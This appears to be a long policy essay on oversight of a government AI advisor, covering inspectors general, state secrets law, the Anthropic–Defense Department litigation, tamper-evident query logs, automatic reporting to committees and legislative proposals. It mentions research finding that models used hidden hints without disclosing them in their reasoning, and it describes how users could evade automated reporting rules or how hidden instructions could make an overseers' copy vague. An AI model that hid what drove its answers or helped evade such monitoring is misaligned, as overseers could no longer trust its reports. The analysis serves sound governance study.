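In two of the three cases, Congress and the public learned important facts from specialists inside the executive who could read the files. That source has shrunk since President Trump's mass dismissal of inspectors general in January 2025. By July 2026 the average inspector general's office in a cabinet department had 19 per cent fewer staff than at the end of 2024, and the offices were issuing fewer reports, according to a study by the non-profit Partnership for Public Service, described in *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval* (Newhouse, 2026).

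The privacy board lost more, because Trump dismissed its Democratic members the same month and left it without the three members it needs to act formally. Two of them sued. Reggie Walton, the judge who had confronted the NSA over the phone records in 2009, ruled for them in May 2025, and the government appealed. In November 2026 their lawyer told an appeals court that Congress had shown it wanted the board to be independent by moving it out of the president's office, according to *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). That argument became harder to win in June, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter*. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) recounts how the ruling overturned the 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal.

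The board's staff have continued to publish. *Oversight Reports*, PCLOB's list of its own reports, includes a staff report on Section 702 that calls the programme one of the country's most valuable tools and finds that the 2024 reforms are protecting privacy. Those conclusions may be correct, but no independent members have endorsed the report, so readers have more reason to wonder what the staff felt free to write. The list now carries a notice that any part of the older documents that conflicts with Trump's executive orders is "inoperative".

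The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is safer from the president because it belongs to Congress, and only Congress can remove its head. In 2025 it turned away a team from Trump's cost-cutting programme on those grounds. However, it has poor access to intelligence. Under a 2011 directive from Clapper, intelligence agencies should generally cooperate with the GAO but may not give it information for reviews of their core work, which includes intelligence analyses and analytical products. An agency could plausibly count every answer from an AI advisor as core work.

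### The double black box

In an article for Just Security, Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, describes national security decisions as a black box because classification hides them from outsiders. Many AI systems are black boxes too, because their users, and often their developers, cannot tell how they reached a particular recommendation. A government that uses such a system in secret is hiding from outsiders a process that its own officials cannot explain.

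AI opacity changes the third and fourth kinds of ignorance more than secrecy does. The NSA's staff knew, at least collectively, how its programmes worked, so a determined overseer could have got an explanation by putting the right engineers in one room. With an opaque system, the official being questioned may understand it no better than the overseer does. If a president imposed sanctions on an AI advisor's recommendation and a senator asked why the advisor preferred them to a blockade, it might be that nobody knew.

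Deeks's metaphor fits an advisor less closely than it fits software that picks out targets in drone footage, because an advisor can give its reasons in ordinary language when asked. A reader can check those reasons against the evidence, but they are weaker proof of what caused the answer. Researchers at Anthropic found in 2025 that the models they tested often used a hint hidden in a question without mentioning it in their written reasoning. Later models may disclose such influences more reliably, but an overseer would need tests to know that.

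In her review of Deeks's book, Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a legal institute, points out that existing notice laws assume separate actions that somebody can report, whereas an AI system may run all day in the background (Patel (2025), in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*). She also doubts that members of Congress or their staff could evaluate the system's output if they received it. Deeks hopes that technology companies and foreign allies will sometimes act as informants, since they see things Congress doesn't. Patel replies that the companies are eager to sell AI to the security agencies and have their own reasons to be careless or untruthful. The companies' conduct in 2026 has been more mixed than she describes.

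### Query logs

The Senate staff's experience suggests that a complete query log would do more than any other remedy. The staff learned things from the files that they had not learned from years of briefings, but they could not recover what was on the missing videotapes.

The executive would normally keep the log and could alter it, but a well-understood technique makes tampering visible. A cryptographic hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a text. Changing a single letter of the text changes the code, and nobody can work back from the code to the text. The log's software would calculate a code for each entry from that entry and the previous code, linking the entries in a chain. If an official later altered or removed an entry, the codes from that point on would no longer match. Every evening the agency would send the newest code to a judge or a committee. The recipient would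 learn nothing about the questions, but could prove years later that somebody had changed the log.

This would not recover a deleted entry unless someone outside the executive held an encrypted copy, perhaps with a court keeping the key. It would also miss any question an official put to an unrecorded copy of the system. Overseers could require the software to log each question before answering it, and could compare the log with the machine's computing time, which would be hard to fake consistently. But they would need the right to inspect the machine.

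Someone also has to read the log. Suppose that officials ask a million questions a year and reviewers read a random 1 per cent of them, or 10,000. If a hundred of the million are abusive, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 63 per cent. If only one is abusive, the chance is 1 per cent. Random sampling would therefore probably detect repeated abuse, but it would almost certainly miss a president's single question about his opponents. To catch that question, reviewers would have to read everything from the most senior users, and executive privilege protects that part of the log best.

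### Automatic reports to committees

Software could do some of the overseers' reading. Besides an AI that raises the alarm on its own, Lawfare suggests research on government AI that sends designated committees real-time updates or complies automatically with subpoenas. A second AI system might also audit the first and report only whether it broke a rule, which would avoid disclosing secrets.

With automatic reporting, no official decides whether Congress needs to know. Its weak point is the rule for what counts as reportable. Whoever writes that rule controls what the committees hear, and the executive could narrow it in a routine software update. Users would also learn which words trigger a report and spread their requests over several questions to avoid them. The rule could also be too broad, sending a committee so many alerts, say 400 a day, that it is in practice no better informed than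 if it received none.

Overseers could have cleared inspectors submit forbidden questions without warning and then count how many alerts arrive, much as airports test their scanners. They would need to repeat the test after every update. The phone records case suggests also sending the reports to members of both parties and to at least one body outside the committee, so that a single chairman cannot withhold them.

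### Technical staff for Congress

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to give it its own technical advisers. The office wrote some 750 studies on subjects from acid rain to missile defence. The new Republican majority stopped its funding in 1995 to save about $20 million a year. Many, including Just Security, have called for its return, and the GAO has built up a science and technology team that does part of the same work.

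Congress would hire these experts, so the executive branch could not dismiss them or edit their reports. The executive could still keep material from them by refusing them clearances. A technical office would have been of little use to Rockefeller in 2003, because he was not allowed to consult anyone. If experts had the same access as the members they serve, they would remedy members' ignorance of the technology and help a great deal in judging results, but they would do almost nothing about undisclosed activities. Congress can also remove this safeguard itself, as it once did to save a trivial sum.

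### The overseers' own advisor

The most ambitious remedy is to give overseers the same advisor, or one as good. Caputo argues that AI could let courts and Congress query huge records cheaply and test an agency's evidence and assumptions, where today they often check little more than whether a paper trail exists. An AI system could read the six million pages behind the interrogation study in days, probably for tens of thousands of dollars at commercial prices. But the CIA's conditions accounted for most of the study's cost and much of its delay, and a faster reader would still have had to wait for the documents.

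If the executive ran the system, it could see the committee's questions and infer what the committee suspected. The search of 2014 gives committees reason to take this risk seriously. The executive could also give the committee's version hidden instructions to be vague on certain subjects. Congress would be safer with its own copy on its own computers. Engineers could use hash codes to check that its files matched those the executive used, and a committee could put the same test questions to both copies.

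An identical copy of the executive's AI advisor would have the same blind spots and would likely approve the advisor's bad advice. A rival company's model would be better for auditing, even if it were somewhat weaker, because finding the flaw in a plan can be easier than devising the plan. Overseers can already buy such a model, but they can't buy the executive's files, and without those even a brilliant system would only be guessing about what officials had done.

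Of the three test questions, this remedy would best address the one about defeating a bill's opponents, because the opponents could ask the advisor how to defend themselves. But they might never get to use it if a committee chairman from the president's party controlled access. The law would therefore have to give each party's members of Congress their own account, with questions that the other party could not read.

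## Why courts and committees seldom overrule the executive

Overseers often side with the executive even when they have the facts. The FISA court approves nearly every final application, and the Senate intelligence committee let James Clapper's false answer stand for three months although its members knew the truth. They do so partly out of deference, accepting the executive's judgement without deciding the question independently.

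Judges defer to the executive for two reasons. Officials usually know more about a danger than a judge does, and the Constitution gives some decisions to the president, whether or not he decides well. Judges can also decline to hear a case, and then nobody outside the executive rules on whether it acted lawfully. This matters for an AI advisor because better information for judges would weaken the first reason for deference but not the second, and judges could still decline cases.

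### Evidence that judges never read

In October 1948 an Air Force B-29 bomber carrying secret electronic equipment crashed near Waycross, Georgia, killing nine men. Three of them were civilian engineers, and their widows sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused to show it even to the trial judge in private, so he ruled for the widows.

In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court reversed the lower court by six votes to three and set the rule for claiming the state secrets privilege. The head of a department must claim it formally after considering the matter personally. The judge then decides whether there is a "reasonable danger" that disclosure would expose military secrets. If there is, she should not insist on seeing the document, even alone in her chambers. She should examine the claim more closely when a party has a greater need for the evidence, but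 no amount of need can defeat a valid claim.

The justices never read the report. An engineer's daughter obtained a declassified copy in 2000, and it described poor maintenance and revealed little about the secret equipment. The families asked the courts to reopen the case, but a federal appeals court refused in 2005, reasoning that officials in the early Cold War could honestly have feared that details of the bomber itself would help an enemy. That may be right, but the justices in 1953 had no way to tell whether the fear was honest or a pretext.

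Judges later used this state secrets privilege to end whole lawsuits. In 2007 an appeals court dismissed the claim of Khaled el-Masri, a German whom the CIA had held in Afghanistan by mistake. In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), a Guantánamo prisoner whom the CIA had waterboarded wanted two former agency contractors to testify for a Polish investigation into a secret prison. The European Court of Human Rights had already found that Poland hosted the prison, but the CIA's director said official confirmation would damage foreign services' trust in the agency. The Supreme Court accepted his prediction and dismissed the request. Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented, arguing that the government mainly wanted to avoid further embarrassment.

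### Decisions that belong to the president

*Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) rests on both grounds for deference. Thomas Egan worked as a labourer at a submarine base in Washington state. The Navy denied him a security clearance, citing criminal convictions and a past drinking problem, and then dismissed him because his job required one. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to three, that the board that hears federal workers' appeals could not review the Navy's reasons. The majority reasoned that the board lacked the expertise to predict who might betray a secret. It also traced the president's control over secrets to his role as commander in chief. On that second ground, Egan would have lost even if the board could predict leaks better than the Navy.

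In the test question about finding likely leakers, an agency could revoke the clearance of everyone on the AI advisor's list and then dismiss them, and under *Egan* no board would examine whether the list was reliable. But the majority left Congress free to provide otherwise by statute, and the Court ruled the same year, in a case about a gay CIA employee, that a dismissed employee could still bring constitutional claims.

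### Cases that never start

A plaintiff in a federal court needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. Secrecy makes this hard to show. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702 on the day it became law in 2008, because they regularly spoke to the kind of foreigners it would target. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that they lacked standing. The majority held that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending" and that theirs depended on a chain of guesses: that officials would target their contacts, use Section 702 to do it, get the FISA court's approval, succeed in intercepting the communications, and catch the plaintiffs' own conversations.

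The government had assured the justices that someone could still bring a challenge, because prosecutors would notify any defendant against whom they used Section 702 material. But prosecutors were not doing so, and the Justice Department changed its practice only in October 2013, after Edward Snowden's disclosures.

A person on the list of likely leakers would have more to prove. He would have to show that officials had asked the advisor, that its answer named him, and that the answer stalled his career.

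### When judges ruled against the executive

The best-known exceptions came in wartime, so appeals to secrecy and danger don't always succeed. In June 1971 the Nixon administration tried to stop The New York Times and The Washington Post from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The first trial judge asked officials in closed session which passages would do harm, and their answers did not convince him. The Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers by six votes to three, about two weeks after the government first went to court. Erwin Griswold, who had argued the government's case, wrote in 1989 that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from the publication.

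A year later the justices took on expertise directly. The case, known as *Keith* after the trial judge, concerned a wiretap that the attorney general had approved without a warrant on a man accused of bombing a CIA office in Michigan. Government lawyers argued that domestic security was too subtle and complex for judges to evaluate. The Court rejected this unanimously. Justice Lewis Powell replied that if officials could not explain a threat's significance to a court, one might doubt whether they had probable cause at all. An official who defends a decision by pointing to the advisor's superior understanding would be making the argument that Powell rejected. (The ruling left surveillance of foreign powers open, and Congress dealt with that in FISA.)

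In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), the Supreme Court stopped President Bush from trying Osama bin Laden's former driver before a military commission, because the commission's rules violated the military justice code and the Geneva Conventions. The judges told the president he needed permission from Congress, and less than four months later Congress passed a law authorising new commissions.

In all of these cases, someone affected knew what the government was doing. The newspapers had the documents, the bombing suspect learned of the wiretap during his prosecution, and Hamdan was in detention. The judges could also mostly rule on law and procedure, without deciding how dangerous the enemy was. With a secret question to an advisor, there would usually be no aggrieved party and no skipped procedure for judges to rule on.

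### Anthropic against the Defense Department

The most recent American test concerns the AI company Anthropic, whose model Claude has been used by defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department asked the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that no American company had received before, and told military contractors to stop doing business with it.

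Anthropic sued in both California and Washington on 9 March because officials had relied on two different statutes. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California granted a preliminary injunction against what she called "broad punitive measures" (Fortune, 2026). She delayed it for seven days so that the government could appeal. The government appealed on 2 April, and the appeals court put the matter on hold until the Washington case finished (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*).

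Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on 27 August. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she accepted that courts owe deference on national security. She added, quoting a Supreme Court ruling of 2010, that this does not justify "abdication of the judicial role". She then did something that took no expertise in AI and compared the official reasons with the record:

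- The entire written justification was a four-page memorandum, which officials produced after two of the three actions it was meant to justify.
- The memorandum relied on Anthropic having a back door into Claude after delivery. The government conceded in court that there was none, and that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.
- Days before calling the company a risk, Hegseth had threatened to use a law that would have treated it as essential to national security. Immediately afterwards his department was still negotiating and told Anthropic that a deal was very close.

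She concluded that the government had punished the company for criticising it, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a hearing.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, saw the dispute differently and on 8 April refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reprints the order, in which three judges weighed one company's financial losses against "judicial management" of how the military obtains AI during a war. The judges were deferring to the executive's role, since they expressly left open whether Hegseth had been right.

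On 25 September the same judges upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Gregory Katsas found "ample support" for the department's view. He reasoned that Anthropic was able and willing to enforce its contract terms by training them into the model, and that a defence system might then "fail to engage". He held that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on AI. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that Congress had passed the law to guard against dangers such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that the ruling would leave contractors to choose between accepting the secretary's demands and being labelled a national security threat.

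The two courts applied different statutes, so they did not directly contradict each other, but they read overlapping facts in opposite ways. Lin treated the usage policy as a purely contractual limit that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing in the government's version of Claude. Katsas relied on cases in which restrictions inside the model had stopped government users. Lin had considered one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. The department's worry was not absurd, however. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), who writes for a think tank that backed the government, agrees with Lin that invoking national security can't end judicial review, but thinks she gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military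 uses.

The judges also drew opposite conclusions from the model's opacity. Lin saw no special reason to fear this model, because every such model is a black box. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that, at the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" and seemed to treat this as a reason to accept the department's distrust. If other judges follow her, the difficulty of explaining AI will become an argument for leaving decisions about it to officials.

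Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

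The litigation is good evidence that judges can act within weeks against a president who invokes national security, but much weaker evidence about oversight of an AI advisor. Anthropic knew what had happened to it, could afford lawyers, and could cite the president's and Hegseth's public insults as evidence of motive. No judge had to examine what the department was asking Claude.

### Committees and party control

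Legislators have less reason than judges to defer, since the Constitution gives them military and spending powers of their own, but in practice their scrutiny depends heavily on party. *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006), by the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes, argues that the framers expected Congress to guard its own power, but that members mostly support or oppose a president according to his party. Lawfare makes the same point in discussing AI, describing Congress as driven by partisanship rather than united in defending its powers.

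In *Divided We Govern* (1991), the political scientist David Mayhew found that Congress had run high-profile investigations about as often under unified as under divided party control. But Douglas Kriner and Liam Schwartz (2008) used a broader count of investigative hearings from 1953 to 2006 and found that divided control produced more and longer hearings, most clearly in the House. Kriner and Eric Schickler later found that such hearings lower a president's approval rating, which explains why his opponents are more willing than his allies to hold them.

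Studies of this sort count public hearings, but the intelligence committees do most of their work in private, and their history fits the findings only roughly. A Democratic Senate created the Church Committee under a Republican president, but the committee also exposed what Democratic presidents had done. The Senate's study of CIA interrogations began in 2009, when Democrats held both the Senate and the White House, though it concerned the previous president's programme. Party control seems mainly to affect whether anyone examines the sitting president.

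Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, which *Washington faces new reality after Democratic wave victory* (St. George, 2026) calls a sweeping victory. Khaama Press' *Democrats Win Control of US House and Senate in Midterm* reports that the new majorities take office on 3 January 2027 and plan inquiries into the Iran war, immigration enforcement, pardons and the president's business interests. It also cites AP polling in which many voters wanted Congress to oversee the president more strongly, which gives members an electoral reason for oversight that they usually lack. Forethought had expected opposition control to improve the prospects for rules on government AI.

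Any such law would still need the president's signature, or enough Republican votes to override his veto. None of the planned inquiries concerns what officials ask AI systems, but committees could add the subject, since the Anthropic dispute has made it familiar. A president could also wait out a subpoena, because the fight over it can last longer than a two-year Congress, and a later election could return both branches to one party.

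### Glennon and Goldsmith

Two law professors who had worked in government disagree about how much these checks restrain a president. Michael Glennon, a former counsel to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, argues in *National Security and Double Government* (2014) that outside checks are largely formal. He borrows a distinction Walter Bagehot drew in 1867 between the parts of the British constitution that impress the public and the parts that govern. Glennon argues that Congress, the courts and even the presidency now mostly serve to impress the public, while a few hundred senior managers of the military and intelligence agencies make security policy.

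Jack Goldsmith ran the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel in 2003 and 2004 and withdrew some of its opinions on interrogation and surveillance. In *Power and Constraint* (2012), he argues that presidents after 2001 were watched and constrained more closely than earlier wartime presidents. He attributes this to judges and committees, but also to inspectors general, government lawyers, reporters and activist groups.

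Glennon and Goldsmith both explain why Barack Obama kept so many of George W. Bush's counterterrorism policies after campaigning against them. Glennon argues that the same national security managers stayed in place. Goldsmith argues that courts, Congress and the press had already forced Bush to change the policies into ones a successor could accept. The record supports Goldsmith on outcomes. The Justice Department's revolt changed the warrantless eavesdropping in 2004, the FISA court took over its supervision in 2007, and *Hamdan* led Bush to seek legislation from Congress. But judges and most legislators got involved only after insiders had objected or talked, which supports Glennon.

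Goldsmith's case depends on the many lawyers, analysts and auditors who had to handle each programme, some of whom balked. President Trump has since dismissed many of the inspectors general, and an AI advisor would cut the number of people who know about a plan to perhaps one or two. Glennon's theory would also need changing, because a president with his own source of expert advice would depend much less on the managers. Even if Goldsmith is right about the decade after 2001, an AI advisor could still put the president beyond the scrutiny of most of his watchers.

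### Would a better advisor bring more deference?

One argument is that a national AI advisor would eventually reduce review of the executive to a formality. Overseers defer to people who know more than they do, and an advisor better than any human expert would widen the knowledge gap between the executive and everyone else, so deference would grow.

Suppose a judge would answer a yes-or-no factual question correctly 60 per cent of the time, an official's expert would do so 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The expert alone is right in 0.8 × 0.4 = 32 per cent of cases and the judge alone in 0.2 × 0.6 = 12 per cent, so the expert is right in about 73 per cent of their disagreements. If an AI advisor that is right 95 per cent of the time replaces the expert, the figure rises to about 93 per cent. A judge who wanted only to get the facts right should therefore overrule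 the advisor even less often than she overrules the expert.

But the first step is only partly true. In *Egan* and in the April order on Anthropic, judges deferred partly because of whose decision it was, a reason that applies equally to a foolish president and a well-advised one. Judges have also become less willing to trust expertise in ordinary cases. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court abolished a 40-year-old rule that required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. That ruling concerned the meaning of laws and does not govern how judges treat military predictions.

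The second step depends on who else has such a system. If courts and committees had equally good ones, they would match the executive's skill but still have less access to secret files. Lawfare asks whether the traditional reason for deference would survive in that case. The argument from expertise probably would not, and government lawyers would then rely more on the president's role, state secrets and standing. Equal tools are therefore worth having, but they would mostly shift the dispute to these other grounds.

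The last step is the weakest, because a judge can review how officials reached a decision without judging whether the answer was correct. She can ask whether the official with legal authority made the decision, whether he took the steps the statute requires, and whether his stated reasons match his conduct. Lin did all of this without assessing Claude's code. If an official had consulted an AI advisor, a judge could also ask to see its other answers. When an official asks a question in ten different ways and submits only the reply he likes, that reply is unreliable even though the system is reliable, and the 93 per cent figure no longer applies.

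But an advisor would make procedural review harder. Hegseth's department lost in California partly because its paperwork was thin and careless. With an advisor, it could have spent an afternoon producing 400 pages that completed every statutory step and answered each likely objection. Judges would then need to see when officials wrote the reasons and what they had asked the advisor for, which again requires the query log.

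### Deferring to the machine

Overseers might also accept an official's plan because they trust the advisor that endorsed it. Experiments with chatbots give some reason to expect this. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School gave people reasoning puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Some could consult a chatbot that had been secretly set to get certain puzzles wrong. Compared with people working alone, they were 25 percentage points more accurate when the chatbot was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Access to the chatbot also made them more confident. Paying people for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback helped, but they still did worse when the chatbot was wrong.

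Professional training does not remove the problem. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a small randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. Doctors who saw chatbot advice with deliberate errors in half the cases scored about 73 per cent on diagnosis, compared with 85 per cent for those who saw sound advice. Judges have made similar mistakes at work. In 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, withdrew rulings that contained errors, and later told the Senate Judiciary Committee's chairman that junior staff had used AI tools to draft them.

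A randomised field trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, found that giving a judge an algorithm's risk scores did not significantly change how often bail decisions were right. But a bare number is easier to ignore than a fluent argument. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a chatbot's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the chatbot gave links to sources or its explanation was visibly inconsistent.

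The systems in all these experiments made many mistakes. If an advisor were better than any expert, overseers would usually be right to trust its answer to the question it was asked. Over-reliance on its facts is therefore a smaller worry than overseers treating a correct answer to the official's question as an answer to their own. An advisor could be right that a certain campaign would defeat the bill's opponents, and a committee would still have to decide whether the government should be running that campaign.

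One partial remedy is for a reviewer, such as a judge, to write down her provisional view and the questions she wants answered before she reads what the advisor told the official. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that designs that make people think before they see an AI's suggestion reduced over-reliance, though participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

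## Proposals to adapt the model to government AI

Researchers have proposed several ways to extend the oversight of secret activity to the government's use of AI. Most borrow from an existing mechanism, such as the covert action finding, Senate confirmation or the launch procedures for nuclear weapons. The proposals mainly address weapons, surveillance, hacking tools or AI that does officials' work, rather than AI that answers questions, so some of their rules fit an advisor better than others.

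### A presidential signature for dangerous tools

The closest copy of the covert action law comes from Deeks (2023), in *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?*. Her framework statute would have four main parts:

1. Congress would define high-risk tools. These would be tools that carry a substantial danger to human life, and tools whose exposure in a leak could foreseeably do serious harm to America's relations with other governments or their armed forces.
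2. The president could not authorise such a tool until he had signed an "AI Determination". This would describe the tool, name the agencies allowed to use it, and conclude that its use was necessary, lawful and worth the risk.
3. He would notify certain committees soon after signing. He would then keep them "fully and currently informed" about the tool, including significant failures and changes in its use.
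4. Nobody could use high-risk AI in ways intended to influence American politics, public opinion, policies or media, or highly likely to do so.

Deeks expects that requiring a signature would improve decisions inside the executive. Various administrations have had lawyers from several agencies review draft covert action findings, and she thinks a similar group would form for AI. According to Carnegie Mellon University, she also argues that people agree more easily about procedure than about substance. In the 1970s, Congress created two committees and a court but failed to agree on a charter defining what the agencies could do, which supports her argument.

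If Congress could not pass a framework statute, Deeks would accept a law requiring reports on national security AI. She also suggests a Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence. In her Just Security article, the committee would have a permanent staff and a subcommittee on national security, and would serve as an in-house think tank. That would make it much weaker than the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which controlled legislation and could delay decisions.

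Patel asks whether such a law would give the committees all of a system's output, a list of it, or case studies. A presidential memorandum of October 2024 told agencies to list their high-impact national security AI systems every year, and one of her suggestions is that Congress require them to publish unclassified summaries. That would work well for an agency with forty narrow tools, but a general advisor would appear as a single entry, however many uses it had.

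### A ban that only Congress can lift

Under a notice law, including the one Deeks proposes, the president can proceed while Congress debates. O'Keefe would instead have Congress name certain "Protected Use Cases" and forbid the government to use AI in them unless a statute allowed it. He suggests criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence work and domestic military deployments.

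To lift the ban for one system, the president would send Congress a detailed proposal covering the model, its test results and safeguards, who could use it and for what, and which changes he could make later. Congress could amend the proposal and would then vote on it as an ordinary bill. Congress would exempt narrow AI systems and testing from the start.

O'Keefe compares this with Senate confirmation. If a few AI systems could do nearly all the work of a department, their design would matter at least as much as the choice of its head. Legislators can't write rules in advance for every design decision, but they can judge a particular system, much as they judge a nominee's record and character. The comparison is weaker for an advisor, because presidents choose their national security advisers and most other White House staff without Senate confirmation.

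O'Keefe concedes that gridlock in a polarised Congress might cripple the government's ability to use AI, and answers mostly that an automated executive without stronger oversight would be worse. He adds that early Congresses controlled spending down to the number of troops and their daily rations, but that precedent is not very reassuring about today's Congress. His design is a better answer to the objection, because many agencies would fall outside the ban and an executive that needed a vote would have a reason to bargain. Delay would also hurt those who want to use the system, whereas under notice laws it helps them.

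An executive might ignore the ban. O'Keefe would impose civil and criminal penalties on federal employees and suppliers who wilfully broke it, modelled on the Antideficiency Act, which punishes officials who spend money Congress has not provided. As far as is publicly known, no official has been convicted under that Act. The Justice Department would have to prosecute, but it answers to the president, who may have ordered the violation and could pardon the offender. A supplier has more to fear, because a later administration could still prosecute it. But a supplier whose contract stops it from keeping any record of the questions could plausibly say it knew nothing.

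### Why the approval must be a law

In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a "legislative veto" that let either house of Congress alone overrule decisions to suspend a person's deportation. An immigration judge had let Jagdish Rai Chadha, a Kenyan-born student who had overstayed his visa, remain in the United States because deportation would have caused him extreme hardship, and the House overruled that decision in 1975. The Court held, by seven votes to two, that Congress can change a person's legal rights only if both houses pass a bill and the president has the chance to veto it. Justice Byron White pointed out in dissent that nearly 200 laws contained similar clauses, and that Congress relied on them to control the powers it delegated.

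Under *Chadha*, Congress cannot let an intelligence committee or a single house cancel a president's approval of an AI advisor. O'Keefe's scheme complies because Congress would lift the ban by passing an ordinary law. Either house could keep the ban in place by not passing that law, which would give it nearly the same power as the veto the Court struck down. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, suggested a similar technique for agency rules in 1984.

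The drawback is that Congress needs the president's signature, or a two-thirds majority in each house, to create the ban. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the Democrats will have at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats from January. If every member votes, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so up to 31 Republican representatives and at least 11 Republican senators would have to join them.

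Congressional committees can informally keep the kind of veto that *Chadha* bars them from writing into law. The Pentagon still asks the committees that control its money before it moves large sums between programmes, because those committees also write its next budget. Committees could likewise insist that agencies ask them before giving the advisor to a new group of users. This arrangement would not need the president's signature, though courts would not enforce it.

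### Faster notice to more people

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, reach oversight from foreign policy. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, since a rival who feared this might attack first. Part of their answer is to make presidential promises more credible by ensuring that more people at home would know if a president broke them. They suggest that the government could:

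- set a fixed number of days in place of the "timely fashion" rule for delayed notice of covert action
- delete the clause that lets a president keep renewing Gang of Eight limits after 180 days
- also notify the armed services and foreign affairs committees when a covert action amounts to a use of force
- stop classing secret programmes for AI-derived weapons as "waived", a status that lets the defence secretary share information with only the leading members and a few staff of the relevant committees.

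They would also like Congress to insist on being consulted before a first strike, but they show how easily the definitions in such a law could exclude AI attacks. A 2014 bill on war powers covered combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack with AI-designed weapons might involve no soldiers and last only a few hours.

Patell and Guest's argument helps answer the claim that oversight would slow the country down against foreign rivals. Forethought takes that claim seriously, noting that protecting democracy only matters if the democracy survives foreign competition. Patell and Guest in effect reply that restraint is itself a form of security, because it makes a preventive war less likely. They admit that these measures would not fully reassure a rival who was already sure that America would gain overwhelming power and abuse it. In any case, the objection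 about delay has little force against giving the committees notice, since a briefing takes an hour or two, while passing a law to approve a system could take most of a year.

Malik and colleagues propose that the government notify an oversight committee within 72 hours of deciding to deploy an autonomous cyber weapon, meaning one that can start an operation without a person approving each attack. The rule would cover offensive use that might affect civilian infrastructure. The government would tell the committee who was responsible, confirm that officials had weighed the expected harm against the military gain, and identify the targets and foreseeable side effects.

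To address the objection about secrecy, the proposal would leave the underlying evidence out of the notice. A minister could also postpone the committee's review during the operation, but would have to give reasons and allow the review once the operation ended. This provision comes from Canada's rule on ongoing operations.

The committee would then question the staff who carried out the internal review. Malik and colleagues argue that a false written notice is easy to produce, but that officials would struggle to keep a false story consistent under repeated questioning. They acknowledge that nobody has tested this in a classified setting. British experience is a reason for caution, because inspectors accepted MI5's false account of Agent X until a journalist disproved it.

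The gain for the United States would also be smaller than the researchers suggest, because a 48-hour rule that they leave out already covers sensitive cyber operations. Their proposal would mainly add operations that the Pentagon rates as low-risk and count the deadline from when officials approve a deployment.

Malik and colleagues recognise that an executive could escape their rule by never making the internal finding that triggers it, so they would tie the duty to the authorisation of the weapon instead. An AI advisor makes the duty easier to avoid, because nobody has to authorise a question before it is asked.

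### Shared control of a government project

Other proposals assume that the government will build or run the most capable AI itself. Drawing on interviews with more than 100 specialists, Harris and Harris (2025) warn in *America's Superintelligence Project* that one person at a console might launch a crippling cyberattack or an automated persuasion campaign without anyone else knowing. They propose remedies modeled on the nuclear chain of command, including independent sign-offs for major decisions, codes and keys, and some way to validate prompts. Nobody on the project would be allowed to query the AI alone if testers rated its persuasive powers high enough.

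Requiring more than one person to agree to major decisions comes closest to controlling an advisor's individual answers, but Harris and Harris leave most of the details as questions for the project's designers, such as how many people must agree and which decisions count as major. They also note that an officer who handles nuclear weapons has few choices, roughly where to aim and whether to launch, while someone writing a prompt can ask for anything.

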